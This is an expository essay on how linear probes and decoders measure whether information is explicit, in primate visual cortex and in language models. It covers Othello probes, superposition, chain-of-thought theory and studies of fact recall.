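Linear decoding became the usual test of explicitness in research on how the brain recognises objects. In *Untangling invariant object recognition*, DiCarlo and Cox (2007) described object recognition geometrically. The eye has about 100 million light receptors, which feed about a million ganglion cells that send signals to the brain. If each ganglion cell's firing rate is one number, every glimpse is a point in a million-dimensional space. As a face turns, moves or comes closer, its point travels over a curved surface, which DiCarlo and Cox call the object's *manifold*.

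A second face has its own manifold. If a flat plane can separate the two manifolds, a weighted sum with a cut-off can tell the faces apart from any angle. No plane can separate them in the retina, because they are tangled like two sheets of paper crumpled together. The manifolds never cross, so the retina still contains information about which face is present, but only implicitly. DiCarlo and Cox illustrated this with computer models of two faces, drawn in 120-by-120-pixel images. Mild changes in pose, position, size and lighting were enough to tangle the manifolds.

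They chose linear decoders because a single neuron can do roughly the same computation. They acknowledged that one could also describe recognition as a single very complicated decision about the retinal image, and that the two descriptions differ largely in terminology. But they thought it more productive to separate building a good representation from the simple decision at the end, because the brain processes images in stages. Signals pass through areas V1, V2 and V4 before they reach the inferotemporal cortex (IT). Linear decoders can identify an object's category from IT activity less than 300 milliseconds after an image appears.

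Recognising an object means ignoring its position and apparent size, so IT might be expected to discard both. Hong, Yamins and colleagues tested this in *IT Cortex Contains a General-Purpose Visual Object Representation* (2014; full study published in 2016), using recordings from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. The monkeys saw 5,760 images of 64 objects in eight categories, such as animals, boats and chairs. The researchers varied each object's position, size and pose at random and placed it in front of an unrelated photograph, so the background gave no clue about the object. They trained linear decoders on three-quarters of the images and tested them on the rest.

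IT supported better decoding than V4 for every property they measured, including position and size. The stages that make an object's category easier to extract therefore do the same for its position, at least in cluttered scenes. IT lost its advantage when the images were striped patches on a plain grey background, probably because the only active neurons in an early area are then those that respond to the patch's location, so a weighted sum can recover the location directly. In a photograph, many other things activate early neurons, and the brain has to separate the object from them first. The images, as well as the decoder, therefore affect which area makes position more explicit.

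In *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables*, Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026) reanalyzed these recordings and expressed the difficulty of decoding as a number of neurons. They divided a property such as size into five ranges and took the responses to 15 images in each. They then randomly mixed the recorded signals into fewer and fewer numbers. The *critical dimension* is the smallest number of mixed signals that gives at least a 50% chance that some weighted sum of them yields the right value, within a chosen tolerance, for all 75 images. For size, horizontal position and vertical position, it was lower in V4 than in the raw pixels, and lower still in IT.

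Slatton and colleagues interpret the critical dimension as the number of neurons that a reader in the next stage needs. On this reading, it measures how hard information is to recover, as Kirsh's measure does, but it counts inputs instead of steps. However, it requires only that a suitable weighted sum exists for those 75 images. It doesn't show how many examples the reader would need to find that sum, or how well the sum would work on new images.

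Decoders that use a single pattern of activity also miss information in how neural activity changes over time. *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass* (2026) gave 20 successive 10-millisecond recordings of IT activity to a small recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. The network identified the object's category more accurately than linear decoders that used activity from one or two moments or an average over time. Its greater power as a decoder did not explain the difference, because it did no better than the corresponding linear decoder when given the same pattern at every step. Shuffling the order of the recordings also lowered its accuracy. The improvement therefore came from information in the order of events, which the linear decoders never received.

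### How strong a probe may be

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes for artificial networks in 2016 and found that image classes became easier for a linear probe to separate at deeper layers. Researchers soon used probes to look for grammar in language models. Many of these probes had hidden layers, so it was unclear whether the activations already encoded the grammar or the probe had learned it from the labels.

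In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed the control task that Voita and Titov later used. It assigns each word a random label, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the labels. Hewitt and Liang subtracted the probe's accuracy on the random labels from its accuracy on real parts of speech, and called the difference *selectivity*.

On the first layer of the language model ELMo, a linear probe labelled about 97.2% of parts of speech correctly and 71.2% of the random labels, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Since the larger probe was much better at memorising labels but barely better at identifying parts of speech, its high score is weaker evidence that the activations make parts of speech explicit.

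Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy could also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but their selectivity was higher, at about 31 points. This may be because the second layer makes each word's identity harder to recover while keeping its part of speech nearly as easy to recover.

In 2020, Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued that researchers who want to know how much information a representation contains should instead use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, because a weaker one can only underestimate the amount.

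They also pointed out that the result would then reveal little. By the data processing inequality, a network's activations can't contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself. If different sentences always produce different activations, no information is lost either. An ideal probe would then do equally well on every layer, on an untrained network with the same property, and on the original text. With enough computation and labelled examples, the probe could reconstruct the sentence and analyse it. Its success would show only that the sentence has a grammatical structure, which was already known.

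The two sides were measuring different things. Pimentel's argument is right about the total amount of information, but researchers who want to know what training a network achieves usually care about how easy the information is to extract. Later in 2020, Pimentel and another group of colleagues proposed plotting the best accuracy that probes achieve at each level of complexity. The plot shows how much accuracy improves as complexity increases, so researchers don't have to choose one permitted probe. Voita and Titov's description lengths combine accuracy and complexity in one number.

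The dispute didn't produce an agreed limit on probes, but it changed what counts as good evidence. Reporting a probe's accuracy is no longer enough without also giving the type of probe and a comparison, such as results with random labels or an untrained network. Tests of which algorithm a network uses later ran into the same difficulty when Sutter and colleagues showed that sufficiently flexible maps can match almost any algorithm to a network.

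### The Othello board

Experiments on the board game Othello show that a probe's result can also depend on how researchers define the property. Two players, one using black discs and the other white, take turns placing a disc on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so someone who has only the list of moves must do a lot of work to reconstruct the board.

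In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer language model only to predict the next move in lists of moves from about 20 million randomly generated games. They didn't give it the board or the rules. After training, its preferred next move was illegal only about 0.01% of the time, compared with about 93% for the untrained network. It could have done this by memorising common sequences or by keeping track of the board.

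To distinguish these possibilities, Li and colleagues saved the model's 512 activations after each move. For each square, they trained a probe to say whether it was empty, black or white. Even on the best layer, linear probes were wrong about 20.4% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time on the best layer. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong about 25% of the time, so the probes had not simply learned to work out the board from the moves. They concluded that the model represented the board, but in a non-linear form.

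In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg labelled each occupied square "mine" if its disc belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of "black" or "white". With these labels, linear probes were right more than 99% of the time on the later layers.

| Probe | Labels | Network | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Empty, black, white | Untrained | About 27% |
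| Linear | Empty, black, white | Trained | 20.4% |
| One hidden layer | Empty, black, white | Untrained | About 25% |
| One hidden layer | Empty, black, white | Trained | 1.7% |
| Linear | Empty, mine, yours | Trained | About 0.5% |

The difference arises because a linear decoder can't compute the exclusive-or of two bits. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if that player is Black and 0 otherwise. The disc is black when m and b are equal and white when they differ. Activations can therefore make both m and b explicit even though no weighted sum of those activations gives the disc's colour.

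This also roughly explains the linear probes' error rate. Averaged over a game, slightly more than half the squares hold a disc. A probe that could tell which squares were empty but had to guess the colour of every disc would get about 27% of all squares wrong. The actual probes did somewhat better, perhaps because some squares tend to hold one colour. In a dataset containing only positions where it is Black's turn, "mine" and "black" mean the same thing, and a linear probe for colour works well.

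The model's representation of the board suits its task. Whether a move is legal depends on where the mover's and the opponent's discs are, and the rule is the same for both players. A network that represented discs as "mine" and "yours" could use one set of weights for every move, whereas one that represented them as black and white would have to treat the two players' turns differently.

Li and colleagues were therefore right that a weighted sum of the activations is not enough to extract a disc's colour, and that a decoder with one hidden layer is. Their conclusion about the board as a whole went too far, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert the colours into "mine" and "yours" labels and back. A failed linear probe shows only that the information is not linear under the description being tested.

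This gives researchers some freedom to search for labels until a linear probe succeeds, which could make almost anything look explicit. For example, they could define a label by the sign of a weighted sum they had already chosen. Nanda and colleagues' labels are hard to dismiss this way because the definition is short, comes from the rules of the game, and works for every square.

Both groups also changed the activations to see whether the model's moves would change accordingly. Li and colleagues adjusted them until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out, from 2.7 to 0.12. Even for boards that can't arise in a legal game, the average fell from 2.6 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues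 got similarly good results more simply, by moving the activations along the direction that their linear probe used to distinguish "mine" from "yours". The model was therefore using its internal representation of the board to predict moves.

### Superposed codes

Adding many items together can make them hard to recover, even when each item is in a simple form. Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations*, studied codes that store a sequence of symbols in one list of numbers. Each symbol in the alphabet has its own random list of 500 values, each 1 or −1. To store a sequence, a program rearranges each symbol's list according to the symbol's position, then adds the lists together.

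To find the symbol in the third position, the simplest decoder undoes the rearrangement for that position. It then scores every symbol in the alphabet by multiplying the result by that symbol's list, number by number, and adding the products. The correct symbol contributes exactly 500 to its own score, because 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 are both 1. The other stored symbols add random interference. The decoder chooses the symbol with the highest score.

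With ten stored symbols, the interference is typically about 67 in either direction, so the decoder almost always picks the correct symbol. With 95 symbols from an alphabet of 100, the interference is typically about 217, and the highest score among the 99 wrong symbols averages about 545. The decoder therefore picks a wrong symbol more than half the time, although the code still determines nearly the whole sequence.

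A decoder can be more accurate if it identifies symbols one at a time. It starts with the symbol it can identify most confidently and subtracts that symbol's list from the total, which reduces the interference for the others. It then scores the remaining positions again. The decoder starts with the most certain symbol because subtracting the wrong list would add interference. Other methods search for all the symbols at once, using the fact that only one symbol can occupy each position. Kleyko and colleagues got the best results by combining a search of this kind with repeated subtraction.

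For an alphabet of 100 symbols, the best result in earlier work was 0.60 bits per number in the list. The combined method reached 1.26. With 500 numbers, this raises the total from 300 bits to 630, or from about 45 symbols' worth to 95. For an alphabet of five, the rate rose from 1.20 to 1.40. Each comparison used the same code, so the gains came from the decoder, and they required considerably more computation.

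Language models may use similar codes. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2022 that small networks can store more features than they have activations by giving the features overlapping directions. This works when few features are present at once, because they then interfere little with each other. Many researchers now look for such features with *sparse autoencoders*, networks that learn to describe activations as the sum of a few directions from a large collection. The usual version chooses the directions in one step, much like the simplest decoder above. Charles O'Neill and colleagues argued in 2024 that this one-step choice can't recover the features as accurately as slower methods, even when the features are recoverable. A feature that a sparse autoencoder misses may therefore still be in the activations.

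### Functions that random layers make readable

Conversely, a linear probe can succeed even when the network has done nothing to prepare the information for use. A linear reader can compute 14 of the 16 yes-or-no functions of two coin flips, all except exclusive-or and its opposite. Suppose a layer feeds the flips into many units, each of which calculates a weighted sum with random weights, adds a random constant, and sets negative totals to zero. Each unit has four responses, one for each possible pair of flips. Once four of the units have response patterns that are not weighted sums of one another, a linear reader of the layer can compute all 16 functions.

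Ten coin flips have 1,024 possible outcomes. By the same argument, 1,024 suitable units let a linear reader compute any yes-or-no function of the ten flips, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions. No network could use more than a tiny fraction of them. Each function is explicit in one sense, because a single weighted sum can extract it.

Testing the probe on new inputs rules out most of these functions in practice. If a function has no pattern, its value for one outcome can't be used to predict its value for another, so the probe would need a label for nearly all 1,024 outcomes. But a simple function, such as the exclusive-or of the first two flips, can be learned from fewer examples, so it can pass the test even though the weights are random.

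Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman found a similar effect in real text in 2018. Probes identified parts of speech surprisingly well from recurrent language networks with random weights when the probes had plenty of labelled examples. With fewer examples, the trained networks had a clear advantage. A probe's success on a trained network is therefore much better evidence when the same probe does worse on an untrained one and needs few examples to succeed.

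### Linear and non-linear features in language models

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models the names of places and used linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activations. For places around the world, probes on the largest model explained about 90% of the variance. Adding a hidden layer to the probe improved the predictions only slightly, which suggests that little of the geographic information needed a more complex decoder.

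Other features need more than one direction to describe them. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that several language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. They tested two of the models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. When they moved the activations to a different point on the circle, the models' answers changed to match the new starting day.

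A linear probe can still identify each day, because a straight line can separate any one point on a circle from the other six. But no weighted sum gives the days evenly spaced numbers from 1 to 7, because Sunday is as close to Monday on the circle as Monday is to Tuesday. As with the Othello board, whether the information looks linear depends on what the researcher trains the probe to predict.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found another curved feature while studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The number of characters already in the line corresponded to a position along a curve that winds through several dimensions. The model could estimate how much room was left by comparing this curve with a similar one for the line's total width.

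The clearest exceptions to linear coding come from much smaller networks. Róbert Csordás and colleagues reported in 2024 that small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence could store each item at a different scale. The items share directions but differ greatly in size, so a decoder has to identify and remove the largest before it can find the others. The researchers could change individual items when they took the scales into account, but not when they assumed that each item had its own direction. Larger networks trained on the same task mostly used separate directions.

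Linear probes are a good place to start with language models, and more complex probes often recover little more. But there are exceptions, so a failed linear probe is weak evidence that the information is absent, particularly if nobody has tried other labels or a slightly more capable probe.

### Information that is decodable but not used

A successful probe also doesn't show whether the network uses the information. Baker and colleagues treat information, usefulness, usable format and actual use as four separate aspects of a representation. When a rat is looking for food in a maze, the texture of the walls may be easy to decode from its brain activity but useless for finding the way. If the rat then tries to climb out, the same information becomes useful, though its format hasn't changed.

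A linear probe tests both whether a network contains the information and whether the information is in one particular usable format, so you can't tell from a failure which condition wasn't met. Baker and colleagues give the example of a brain scan from which a decoder can't extract some information. The brain may still have that information, in activity too local or too brief for the scanner to detect.

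Networks often keep information that their task doesn't require. In 2021, Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues trained language networks to compare pairs of sentences, on data in which a property such as verb tense could not help with the answer. Probes could still identify the property with accuracy well above chance.

Brains can also hold information in a format that is easy to decode before the animal can act on it. Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026), in *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, compared three monkeys that had learned to tell eight objects apart with three that had not. They measured accuracy with d′, which is zero for guessing and rises as answers become more reliable. Monkeys that already knew how the task worked scored 0.50 when they began learning the objects and 2.82 by the end. Yet linear decoders scored 2.70 using activity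 from the inferior temporal cortex of the untrained monkeys.

Linear decoders trained with labels could thus extract much of the information from the untrained monkeys' IT, but the monkeys had not yet learned to read it out for this task. Decoders scored 3.31 on the trained monkeys' IT, so training also seems to make the information there easier to extract. The two groups were different animals, with only three in each, so some of the gap could reflect differences between individuals.

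To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers can remove it and see what changes. Yanai Elazar and colleagues did this with the language model BERT in 2021. They trained a linear probe to identify a property such as part of speech, then changed the activations so that they no longer varied along the direction the probe used. They repeated this with new probes until linear probes did no better than guessing. They then measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words, and compared this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. Removing properties that were easy to decode did not reliably do the most damage, so probing accuracy was a poor guide to how much BERT relied on a property.

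This kind of removal affects only what a linear probe can read. Suppose somebody removed all linear information about black and white discs from the Othello model. The activations could still make explicit which discs were "mine", which were "yours" and whose turn it was, so the model could keep playing as well as before. Its unchanged play wouldn't show that it ignores the position of the discs. Removal can also take away other information the network needs, because a direction that carries one property may carry others.

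Replacing information with a specific alternative gives stronger evidence. If researchers edit a network's activations to change one Othello disc from "yours" to "mine", the rules of the game determine exactly which moves should become legal or illegal. General damage to the network would be unlikely to produce just those changes. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in Claude is convincing for the same reason, because it changed the answer from eight legs to six, the correct number for an ant.

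An intervention that doesn't change a network's answer is harder to interpret than one that does. Thomas McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that when they disabled one attention layer in a language model, later layers often compensated for part of the loss. A network may therefore use information and still give the same answer when researchers remove it from one place, because another part can supply it.

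## What it costs language models to retrieve facts they have learned

A researcher can choose how powerful a probe is, but when a language model answers a question, the model itself has to recover the information. It has only the layers of one forward pass in which to produce the first token of the answer. Each layer does many computations in parallel, and more of them when the text is long, but no layer can use a result that only a later layer computes.

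A model can get more steps of computation by writing. Each token it writes becomes part of its input and goes through all the layers, starting with the first. A *chain of thought*, which is text that a model writes before its answer, lets the model use a result from its last layer as the starting point for further work.

### Problems that take one step after another

Suppose a model receives a list of 100 rearrangements of five numbered cups and must say whether the cups end up in their original order. If it can write, it can note the order after each rearrangement, so it only has to apply one at a time. If it must answer at once, it can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes seven rounds for a hundred rearrangements and ten for a thousand. The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list, but the model has a fixed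 number of layers.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can't solve the cup problem for lists of every length with a fixed number of layers unless it writes intermediate steps. The proof assumes a widely believed conjecture that circuits of fixed depth are weaker than circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. With written steps, a few layers are enough. A transformer that writes T steps can reproduce any circuit with T logic gates by computing one gate at a time and writing down each result.

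Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the cup problem. Without written steps, the networks usually named the right cup about 20% of the time, no better than guessing among five. The researchers also tried using the intermediate orders as extra training labels without letting the network write them down and use them. This helped less than written steps did, so the benefit doesn't come only from the extra information in training. On another task, squaring a number repeatedly and keeping the remainder, a single-layer network could succeed if it wrote down each result.

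The number of written steps has to grow with the size of the problem. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), taking steps in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length adds little power, while taking them in proportion to the length itself adds power on sequential problems. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that is roughly ten steps versus a thousand.

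These theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, so they don't rule out a 60-layer model handling 100 rearrangements at once. They also don't imply that a model must write anything to recall where someone was born, which seems to take very few steps. In practice, writing often helps even for such recall, partly because of how the model stored the fact in training.

### Memorising a text without learning its facts

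A model trained on the internet may have seen almost any question before, so a correct answer doesn't show how the model produced it. To avoid this problem, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people for part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*. Each had a unique name, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a city of work. A program turned each person's facts into a six-sentence biography, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates.

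The researchers trained a small language model from scratch on all the biographies. They then trained it on questions and answers about half the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" Finally, they asked the same questions about the other half. The model had seen these people's biographies but no questions about them.

| Biographies in training | Correct answers about the other half |
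|---|---|
| One per person, facts always in the same order | 9.7% |
| Five per person, reworded, facts always in the same order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five per person, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

When trained on one biography per person, the model could predict the first token of a fact from the words leading up to it more than 99% of the time. Yet it correctly answered fewer than one in ten questions about people in the second half. It did better on birth dates, with 33% correct, because they always came straight after the name. A model more than five times as large also failed, even after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

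Allen-Zhu and Li used nearly linear probes to find out why. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, a probe could identify the employer only about 2% of the time just after the name, but nearly 100% of the time just before the employer appeared. The model had learned to associate each fact with all the facts before it rather than with the name alone. When it had been trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probe could identify all six facts almost perfectly before any of them had appeared.

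In the first case, the employer was still implicit in the weights, since the model could recite the rest of a biography when given its opening. But a question supplies only the name, and the model could not retrieve the employer from the name within one forward pass. Training on questions afterwards did not fix this, but mixing them into the original training raised accuracy to 86.6%, even with one biography per person.

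When the training data included several differently worded biographies for a group of "celebrities", the model also answered more questions about people with only one biography. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which reuses the biography design, likewise treats varied wording as crucial for learning facts and not just text. Real training data often describes famous people in many ways but may mention an obscure person only once.

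### Facts that a model can state but not use

The companion paper, part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), starts with models that could state nearly every fact correctly. The researchers trained them to answer questions that required one step beyond recall, such as whether a person was born in an even month. They also gave each of 100 majors a made-up score from 0 to 99 and asked the models which of two people had the higher-scoring major. Some models had to answer directly, and others could first write down the facts they needed.

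| Task, after training on 50,000 people or pairs | Guessing | Direct answer | Facts written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Whose major has the higher score? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| How far apart are the two scores? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

After 10,000 training examples, the models still got about a quarter of their direct answers wrong when classifying months as odd or even, although there are only twelve months. When comparing majors, they did barely better than guessing even after 2.5 million examples. Including written steps in training made little difference to the comparison when the model later had to answer without them.

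Even part of a fact could be hard to retrieve. A model might correctly give a birth date as October 2, 1996, but fail when asked only for the year. In the training text the year always came after the month and day, and the model needed to write those first.

A fact can therefore be explicit for producing the next token but unavailable to a calculation within the same forward pass. This may be because the fact becomes available only in the last few layers, which leaves too few layers for the calculation. If the model writes the fact down, later forward passes can use it from the first layer.

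Allen-Zhu and Li found similar weaknesses in GPT-4. It could state a tested celebrity's birth date 99% of the time. But when it had to say directly which of two celebrities was born first, it was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910. These results are from 2023, and much newer models do better at combining facts.

### Answers a model can rank but doesn't give

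A wrong answer doesn't prove that the right one is missing from a model. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure what a model knows by how well it ranks possible answers. They take every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question, and calculate the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

K = pairs ranked correctly ÷ all pairs

The scores can come from the model's output or from its activations. *Hidden knowledge* is the amount by which the best score from the activations exceeds the best score from the output.

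One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones gave eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Ranking answers by the probability that the model would write them put only three pairs in the right order. Ranking them by the probability that the model would call them true when asked put five in the right order, and a linear probe on the model's activations ranked all eight correctly.

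Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions and three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. For each question they collected 1,000 answers from the model, and added the reference answer if it wasn't among them. The probe ranked the answers better than the best output-based method for every model and type of question, by an average of 40%. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

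On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect one although the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, including that no correct answer appeared in any wording. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would appear at least once in about 95% of sets of 1,000 attempts, so the model was very unlikely to produce these answers on any one attempt.

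The probe might have computed part of the result itself, but this is less likely because it was linear and its training questions shared no facts with the test questions. It also learned to recognise correct answers mainly from answers the model gave as its first choice, so there is no obvious reason it would favour answers the model almost never gives.

However, the probe receives the answer along with the question, and checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. A question about somebody's spouse has about 8.2 billion people to check, so in practice the candidates have to come from the model. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the reference answer to the list raised it to 32.0%. The activations contain enough information to recognise these answers, but nobody has shown how to get from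 the question to the answer with little computation.

### Missing facts or failed recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate facts that larger models never stored from facts they can't recall. It tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as *encoded* if the model could supply it after seeing the passage that leads up to it, typically about 100 words. It counted as *known* if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it, two in each direction. For example, one question might ask where the band Oasis played its first gig, and another which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club.

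The strongest models had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of them without reasoning first, and 11–12% even with reasoning. Most of their errors with reasoning therefore involved facts they had encoded. Smaller models more often had not encoded the fact. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% for the model with 1 billion weights to 23% for the one with 27 billion.

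Gemini 3 Pro had more trouble recalling rare facts than storing them. It had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Of the encoded facts, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. This fits the biography experiments, in which a fact that appeared in only one form was hard to retrieve in any other way.

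The definitions exaggerate the gap between encoded and known facts, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests but as known only if it passes all four. If a model passed each test 90% of the time, independently, 99% of facts would count as encoded and only 66% as known. Real results aren't independent, and rewording a question made no significant difference, so the definitions can't explain the whole gap. GPT-5 answered direct questions about only 82.9% of the facts it had encoded. The passage may also have helped the model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts.

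There is other evidence for both kinds of failure. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (October 2026) reports that supplying only the first token of the correct answer corrects a large share of errors across 16 models and seven languages. But the first token is also a clue, and if it rules out nearly every other answer, a model may complete the right one without being able to recall the fact.

Some apparent failures to retrieve a fact are only problems with how the model phrases its answer. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examines 300 questions that a model answered correctly before extra training on a specialised subject and incorrectly afterwards, as judged by an automatic comparison with the expected wording. In 77.3% of these cases, the problem was the format or length of the answer. Showing the model four examples of the desired format recovered 90.0% of them.

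*The Cost of Compression* (2026) argues that a model with limited memory must store some facts inaccurately. Its theory covers facts with no pattern, where knowing one doesn't help with another. Under this theory, some errors come from facts the model never learned, and others from facts it compressed too heavily to reproduce. Better prompts can't recover details that the weights no longer contain. The high encoding rates for the largest models were measured on fairly prominent Wikipedia facts, so they don't show that such losses are rare for other facts.

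### Looking up a fact in reverse

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that language models trained on "A is B" often couldn't get from B back to A, a failure they named the *reversal curse*. In one test, GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent. The researchers also trained models on invented people and found that, given a description, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random name.

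Allen-Zhu and Li independently found the same thing in their biographies, where the name always came before the facts. Accuracy was close to zero even when a question gave all the facts about a person and asked only for their first name. Rewording the biographies didn't help. Accuracy improved only when the training text put some of the facts before the name. GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry with *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence from the novel, it produced the next one 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8%.

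A chain of thought can sometimes help a language model retrieve a fact it can't recall directly. To find the Bible verse before a given one, GPT-4 first wrote the given verse's number, subtracted one, and then recited the verse with that number. This works because Bible texts online often print numbers both before and after the verses, so the model can go from text to number and from number to text.

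The effect was much smaller in the models Calderon and colleagues tested. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when asked direct questions and 74% when asked reverse ones. When it reasoned before answering, the difference fell from about nine percentage points to two. The training data may include both directions of prominent facts, so these figures don't show that newer models can reverse a fact they have seen in only one direction.

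Calderon and colleagues also turned the questions into multiple-choice tests, and the reverse questions were then no harder than the direct ones. They conclude that models store the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. Another explanation is that when "Oasis" is one of the options, the model can start from the band and check where it first played, which is the direct question. The test shows that the model can recover the answer from a short list, just as people who can't think of a word ending in "mt" immediately recognise "dreamt".

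### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

Language models recall more facts when they reason before answering, even if the question needs no reasoning. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, this let reasoning models recover 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. Reasoning rarely helped with facts they hadn't encoded, which suggests that the models were mostly retrieving answers rather than deducing them.

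Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. They counted how many questions each model got right at least once in up to 100 attempts. Reasoning raised this number for all three models, and in some cases nearly doubled it, so the models reached answers with reasoning that they did not reach through repeated sampling alone. About 90% of the questions in one of the two datasets needed only a single fact, and the harder questions didn't benefit more.

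To find out how much of this came from extra computation, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one dataset, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Repeating the phrase worked better than writing it once, so the gain wasn't due only to switching the model into its reasoning mode. On the first dataset, accuracy stopped improving after about 2,000 tokens of filler and fell when the filler was longer.

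This filler gives the model more places to compute in parallel, but it doesn't add sequential steps. The phrase is the same whatever the question, so it can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first. Li and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why, in an earlier experiment, writing a row of dots was no better than answering immediately. It is less clear why parallel computation should help a model find a single fact, but the improvement suggests that a model answering directly doesn't always retrieve everything its layers can.

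Filler never did as well as real reasoning over many attempts, so the content of the reasoning matters too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had written while reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and added the rest to the question with reasoning switched off. This worked better than filler of similar length. For example, the model gave the wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, but the right one after receiving a list of the first nine.

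Incorrect facts in a model's reasoning can also mislead it. On the first dataset, the model's final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts in its reasoning were correct, and 26.4% when at least one was wrong. On the second, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably cause both wrong facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

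Models don't necessarily reason as well as they could when recalling facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), telling OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to think step by step raised its recall by 1.1% and 1.3% on two sets of questions, although it already reasons by default. The same instruction didn't help with mathematics, which developers train such models heavily to do. Further training that rewarded correct factual answers also improved recall.

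### Combining two facts without writing

Some questions require a model to retrieve two facts in sequence. To name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a model has to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall who his mother is. If it can write his name first, it can do each lookup in a separate forward pass. Otherwise, it must finish the first lookup in early enough layers that later ones can do the second, as Claude did when it got from webs to spiders to eight legs.

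Sohee Yang and colleagues looked for this two-step process in Llama 2 models in 2024. They tested whether mentioning the song changed the model's activations in a way that made Stevie Wonder's name more likely. They then strengthened this effect and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gave when asked directly about his mother. For some types of question, they found signs of both steps in more than 80% of cases. On average, the evidence was strong for the first step but only moderate for the second. Larger models were better at the first step but not the second.

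The order of the layers seems to be part of the problem. Later in 2024, Eden Biran and colleagues copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model another chance to use them. At least one such copy produced the right answer for up to 66% of the questions a model had answered wrongly. The researchers tried many copies for each question, so the model couldn't use this method by itself, but the result suggests that the second fact was often available and the first step finished too late.

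Boshi Wang and colleagues trained small transformers on invented facts and on two-step conclusions drawn from most of them. The networks soon memorised the training examples, but learned to draw new conclusions only after much longer training, a delayed improvement known as *grokking*. Even then, they couldn't combine facts that had never appeared in a two-step example. The lower layers looked up the first fact and the upper layers the second, so a fact had to be stored in both places to be usable in either position. Training a network only to state a fact by itself doesn't push it to store the second copy.

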